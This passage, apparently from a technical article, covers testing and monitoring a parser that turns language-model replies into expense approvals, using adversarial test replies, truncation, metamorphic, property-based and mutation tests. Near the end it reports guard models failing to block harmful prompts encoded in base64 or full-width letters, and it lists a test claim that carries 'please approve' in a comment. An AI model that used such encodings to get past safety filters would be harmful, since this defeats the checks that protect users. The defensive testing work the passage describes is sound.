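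The auditor can do much better by choosing which replies to check. In the opening example, 500 of 100,000 replies were out of format, and the fallbacks turned 100 of them into false approvals. The numbers below assume that 95% of all decisions are approvals.

| Where the auditor samples | Share of false approvals | Replies needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 0.1% | 2,995 |
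| All approvals | 0.105% | 2,845 |
| Decisions that a fallback read | 20% | 14 |

If each reply takes two minutes to check, the first sample takes about 100 hours and the last takes less than half an hour. Sampling only approvals hardly helps, because nearly all of them are genuine. Sampling the fallbacks requires a log of which method parsed each reply, and it misses the main method's errors.

The formula also assumes that false approvals are spread evenly. If they cluster in claims with medical receipts, someone who samples only from a department that never files such receipts could read thousands of claims without finding a false approval.

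### Tests built from replies that don't approve

Yuan and colleagues suggest working backwards from an error handler to a test that triggers it. For a parser, this means finding every line that can return an approval and writing replies that reach that line without approving. `read_decision` has three such lines. These seven replies test it:

| Kind of reply | Text | Result | Read by |
|---|---|---|---|
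| Negation | `I can't approve this without a receipt.` | approve | keyword |
| Quoted template | `I can't read the receipt, so {"decision": "approve"} doesn't apply.` | approve | field search |
| Wrong field name | `{"verdict": "deny", "reason": "Can't approve without a receipt."}` | approve | keyword |
| Verdict on one check only | `{"status": "cannot_assess", "checks": [{"decision": "approve"}]}` | approve | field search |
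| Truncated | `{"decision": "approve", "reason": "Under the limit, but` | approve | field search |
| Refusal | `I'm not able to help with medical documents.` | deny | default |
| Empty | | deny | default |

The right result for all seven is `undecided`, which the strict parser `read_verdict` returns even if the stop reason is normal. A test that only forbids `approve` catches the wrong results for the first five. The test has to require `undecided` to catch the last two, where the program reports a denial that no review produced.

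Someone other than the parser's author should add to this table, preferably before reading the code. A language model can write refusals in many wordings, but a person should check that each one declines. Any reply the parser misreads in production also belongs in the table.

**Recorded refusals.** Refusals that a test author makes up may differ from the ones a model actually gives. The company can record real refusals by sending the model claims that trigger them, such as unreadable scans and receipts with medical details. It should save the whole response, including the status and stop reason, and have the tests feed it in where the program normally receives the provider's response. A test that starts from the saved text alone would miss a mistake like the one in the earlier function `ask`, which discarded the stop reason.

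Recordings need replacing when the model changes. A set recorded from Claude Haiku 4.5 on the medical prompts in JudgeSense would have been empty, so it would not have helped test a switch to Sonnet 4.5.

**Cutting off at every character.** Truncation can happen anywhere, so the test should try every position:

```python
full = '{"decision": "approve", "reason": "Dinner is under the limit."}'
for n in range(len(full)):
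    assert read_decision(full[:n]) != "approve"
```

The complete reply has 63 characters, so cutting it off early can produce 63 shorter versions, including an empty one. `read_decision` approves the 42 versions that contain at least the first 21 characters, because the word "approve" ends at the 21st. `read_verdict` approves none, because an object without its closing brace is never valid JSON.

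This test doesn't work for verdicts in free text, because "Approve" could be a complete answer or the beginning of "Approve only if a manager signs." Only the stop reason can show whether the reply was cut off.

**Changing a reply in ways that have a known effect.** The developer takes a reply, alters it and checks how the verdict changes, a method called *metamorphic testing*. Starting from a valid approval, the rules for the expense parser are:

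| Change | Required result |
|---|---|
| Swap the order of the fields | approve, as before |
| Move `decision` into a nested object | undecided |
| Put the object inside a sentence that refuses | undecided |
| Add an unknown field such as `only_if` | undecided |
| Write `decision` twice with different values, in either order | undecided |

Nobody has to work out the right verdict for each new reply, so the company can run these changes on thousands of stored approvals without calling the model. For the last change, the test has to assemble the reply text itself. A Python dictionary can't hold the same key twice, so building the reply with `json.dumps` will never produce a repeated field.

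### A property-based test, worked through

The tests so far use replies that somebody thought of. A *property-based test* states a rule and has a library generate inputs that might break it. Here, the rule is that the parser must not return `approve` without an explicit approval, meaning that the whole reply is one JSON object in the requested form.

Purely random text would be useless. The chance that seven random letters spell "approve" is one in 26⁷, or about one in 8 billion. The generator therefore joins pieces that are likely to confuse a parser. It also starts every reply with a refusal, which guarantees that the reply isn't an explicit approval. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, this takes a few lines:

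```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

PIECES = ["approve", "deny", "dis", "not ", "\n", "```",
          '{"decision": "approve"}', '{"decision": "deny"}']

@given(st.lists(st.sampled_from(PIECES), max_size=6))
def test_refusal_never_approves(pieces):
    text = "I can't assess this claim. " + "".join(pieces)
    assert read_decision(text) != "approve"
```

When Hypothesis finds a failure, it looks for a simpler input that still fails. The developer's session would go roughly like this:

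1. The test fails, and Hypothesis reduces the failure to the single piece `approve`. The keyword search caused it, so the developer deletes that search.
2. The test fails again, now on the single piece `{"decision": "approve"}`. The search for the field caused this one, and the developer deletes it too.
3. The test passes. The parser still returns `deny` for every refusal, so the developer changes the assertion to require `undecided`.
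4. The test fails with an empty list of pieces, because the refusal alone produces a denial. The developer changes the last line of the parser to `return "undecided"`, and the test passes.

The parser is now much safer, but it still accepts repeated and unknown fields. This generator can't reveal that, because its texts start with a refusal and so are never valid JSON. A second generator has to build valid JSON objects that contain faults, such as a repeated or unknown field. The suite also needs a few genuine approvals, because a parser that always returned undecided would pass every test of this rule.

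Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, and this generator can produce about 300,000 different lists. The 2024 study of agent defects warns that random testing can't cover everything a model might write. This limit matters a great deal for a parser with many fallbacks. A strict parser rejects most possible replies at the same step, so a modest number of inputs covers it much better.

### Putting faults in on purpose

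A suite that has never failed may be unable to fail. To find out, the developer breaks the parser deliberately, one line at a time, and checks that some test fails each time. Programmers call this *mutation testing*. For `read_verdict` and the function `review` that calls it, useful faults include these:

| Deliberate fault | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Remove the check of the stop reason | A complete approval with the stop reason `refusal` |
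| Remove the check for repeated fields | `"decision": "deny"` followed by `"decision": "approve"` |
| Allow unknown fields | An approval with an `only_if` field |
| Accept any label | A test that requires `undecided` for "approve if signed" |
| In `review`, pay unless the verdict is `deny` | A refusal sent through `review`, with a check that `pay` never ran |

Tests that use recorded refusals might well miss a parser's failure to check the stop reason. If a recorded refusal has empty text, that text fails to parse as JSON whether or not the parser makes this check. To test for the fault, the developer has to construct a refusal whose text looks like a complete approval.

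The second depends on the order of the repeated fields. Python keeps the last one, so if `approve` comes first and `deny` second, the broken parser returns a denial, and a test that only checks that the result isn't `approve` would pass.

Accepting any label wouldn't release money, because `review` pays only if the verdict is exactly `approve`. The claim would still go to a person, but the log would no longer record the cause. The last fault is the most expensive, and testing the parser alone can't catch it because the parser is working correctly.

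### What to count in production

Tests can't cover every way the next model might reply, so the program also needs to record how it reached each verdict. For every reply, the log should contain the verdict, the parsing method that extracted it or the cause of failure, the stop reason, and the versions of the model, prompt and parser. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend calling a fixed version of the model and recording that version with each run.

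The approval rate of each reading method can be misleading. In the running example, 300 of the 500 out-of-format replies contained a verdict. If 95% of those verdicts were approvals, the fallbacks recorded 285 genuine approvals and 100 false ones, an approval rate of 77%. The main method approved 95%, so the fallbacks would look stricter on a dashboard, and someone would have to read the replies to discover the false approvals.

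A sudden rise in fallback use is easier to interpret. If the company processes about 4,800 claims a working day and 0.5% of replies are out of format, the fallbacks should handle about 24 replies a day. If these occur independently, an alert set at 40 a day would go off by chance about twice in 1,000 days. It would go off within minutes of the prompt edit that renamed `decision`, and probably also after a model upgrade that added code fences. With a strict parser, the company can set the same kind of alert on undecided results. These alerts detect only changes, so they would miss a fault that has been there since the first day.

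The program can also check for results that should almost never occur. A count of zero for INCORRECT revealed the faulty parser in the sycophancy study. If an expense reviewer normally denies 5% of claims, a run of 300 claims without a denial should occur by chance about once in 20,000 working days, so it justifies an alert. Such checks catch only large errors. The 100 false approvals a month raise the overall approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the claims.

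### A guard model that seemed to block nothing

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, measured a block rate of zero for a guard model that blocks almost everything. They were studying how two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, respond to encoded harmful prompts. They ran each prompt through the guard once and compared the guard's next-token scores for the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They counted the prompt as blocked if "unsafe" scored higher.

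One of the guards, Llama Guard, writes two newlines before its verdict. At the first position, where the program was reading, the model had put nearly all its probability on a newline and almost none on either label. One label still scored higher than the other, so the comparison always produced a verdict. With invented numbers:

| Position | Newline | Safe label | Unsafe label | Both labels together | Recorded verdict |
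|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 99.90% | 0.08% | 0.02% | 0.10% | safe |
| After the two newlines | 0% | 2% | 98% | 100% | unsafe |

The same error could occur with WildGuard, whose verdict follows the words "Harmful request:". The tokeniser also treats a label with a space before it as a different token from the label alone, so the program has to look up the right one.

Zhang and colleagues now report the average probability on the two labels for every run. If it isn't close to 100%, they treat the run as a format failure rather than a finding. This works better than a rule against zeros, because some of their zeros were real. Neither Llama Guard nor WildGuard blocked any of the 100 harmful prompts in base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits. When the prompts used full-width letters, Llama Guard blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none. The probability on the labels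 distinguishes real zeros like these from reading errors, which can produce the same block rate.

A high average can still hide a rare fault. If the program read the wrong position in 0.5% of replies, the labels' total probability would still average about 99.5%. A payment system should therefore check each reply and record "undecided" when the labels' total probability is low. It should use the probabilities from before any schema restricts them, because a schema that allows only two labels makes their total 100%.

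### Known cases and stored replies

To test the whole system while it is running, the company can file test claims whose correct outcome it knows. A claim without a receipt should be denied, and one with an illegible scan should end as undecided. Another could have "please approve" in the comment field and a date outside the limit. These claims should be processed normally until the payment step, where the program stops them. If one is approved, somebody has to read the model's reply to find out whether the parser misread it or the model misjudged the claim.

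The test set should also include valid claims, because an expense reviewer that approved nothing would pass every known-deny test. Zhang and colleagues ran their guards on harmless prompts for a similar reason, since a guard that flags everything in an unusual format would have a perfect block rate.

Known cases test how the parser handles bad replies only if the model happens to produce one that day. The company can remove that uncertainty by sending a fixed set of bad replies, such as the seven in the table above, through the live parser every day. This also shows whether the version in production is the one the developers tested.

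People should still read some real replies. Each week, a reviewer might check 20 replies that needed fallback parsing or ended as undecided, and 50 from the rest. The reviewer should write down a verdict on each reply before seeing the recorded one, because seeing "approve" in the log makes it easier to read an ambiguous sentence as an approval.

All of this is more useful if the company keeps the raw replies. When a developer finds a bug in the parser, the company can run the corrected version on every past reply and list the decisions that change. In the running example, replacing the fallbacks with a strict parser would change 385 of a month's approvals to undecided. At two minutes each, a person could review those 385 in about 13 hours and find the 100 false approvals among them. Without the stored replies, the company would have to review all the claims again, and sending them back to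 the model might produce different answers.

Zhang and colleagues caught an error of their own because they had kept the raw scores and replies from a separate test of whether a model could decode the encoded prompts. When they rescored the replies, they found that their original exact-match rule had counted genuine decodings as failures.

The same comparison is worth running before any new parser goes live. The developer applies both versions to last month's replies, and a person reads every reply that only the new version approves. The list should be short, and each entry is either a genuine approval that the old parser missed or a false approval caught before release.

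Stored replies may contain the same medical and personal details as the receipts, so the company has to restrict access and set a date for deleting them. If it deletes them while a claim can still be reopened, it can no longer check whether the model approved a disputed payment. The company also has to store the stop reason with the text of each reply, because the strict parser needs both.
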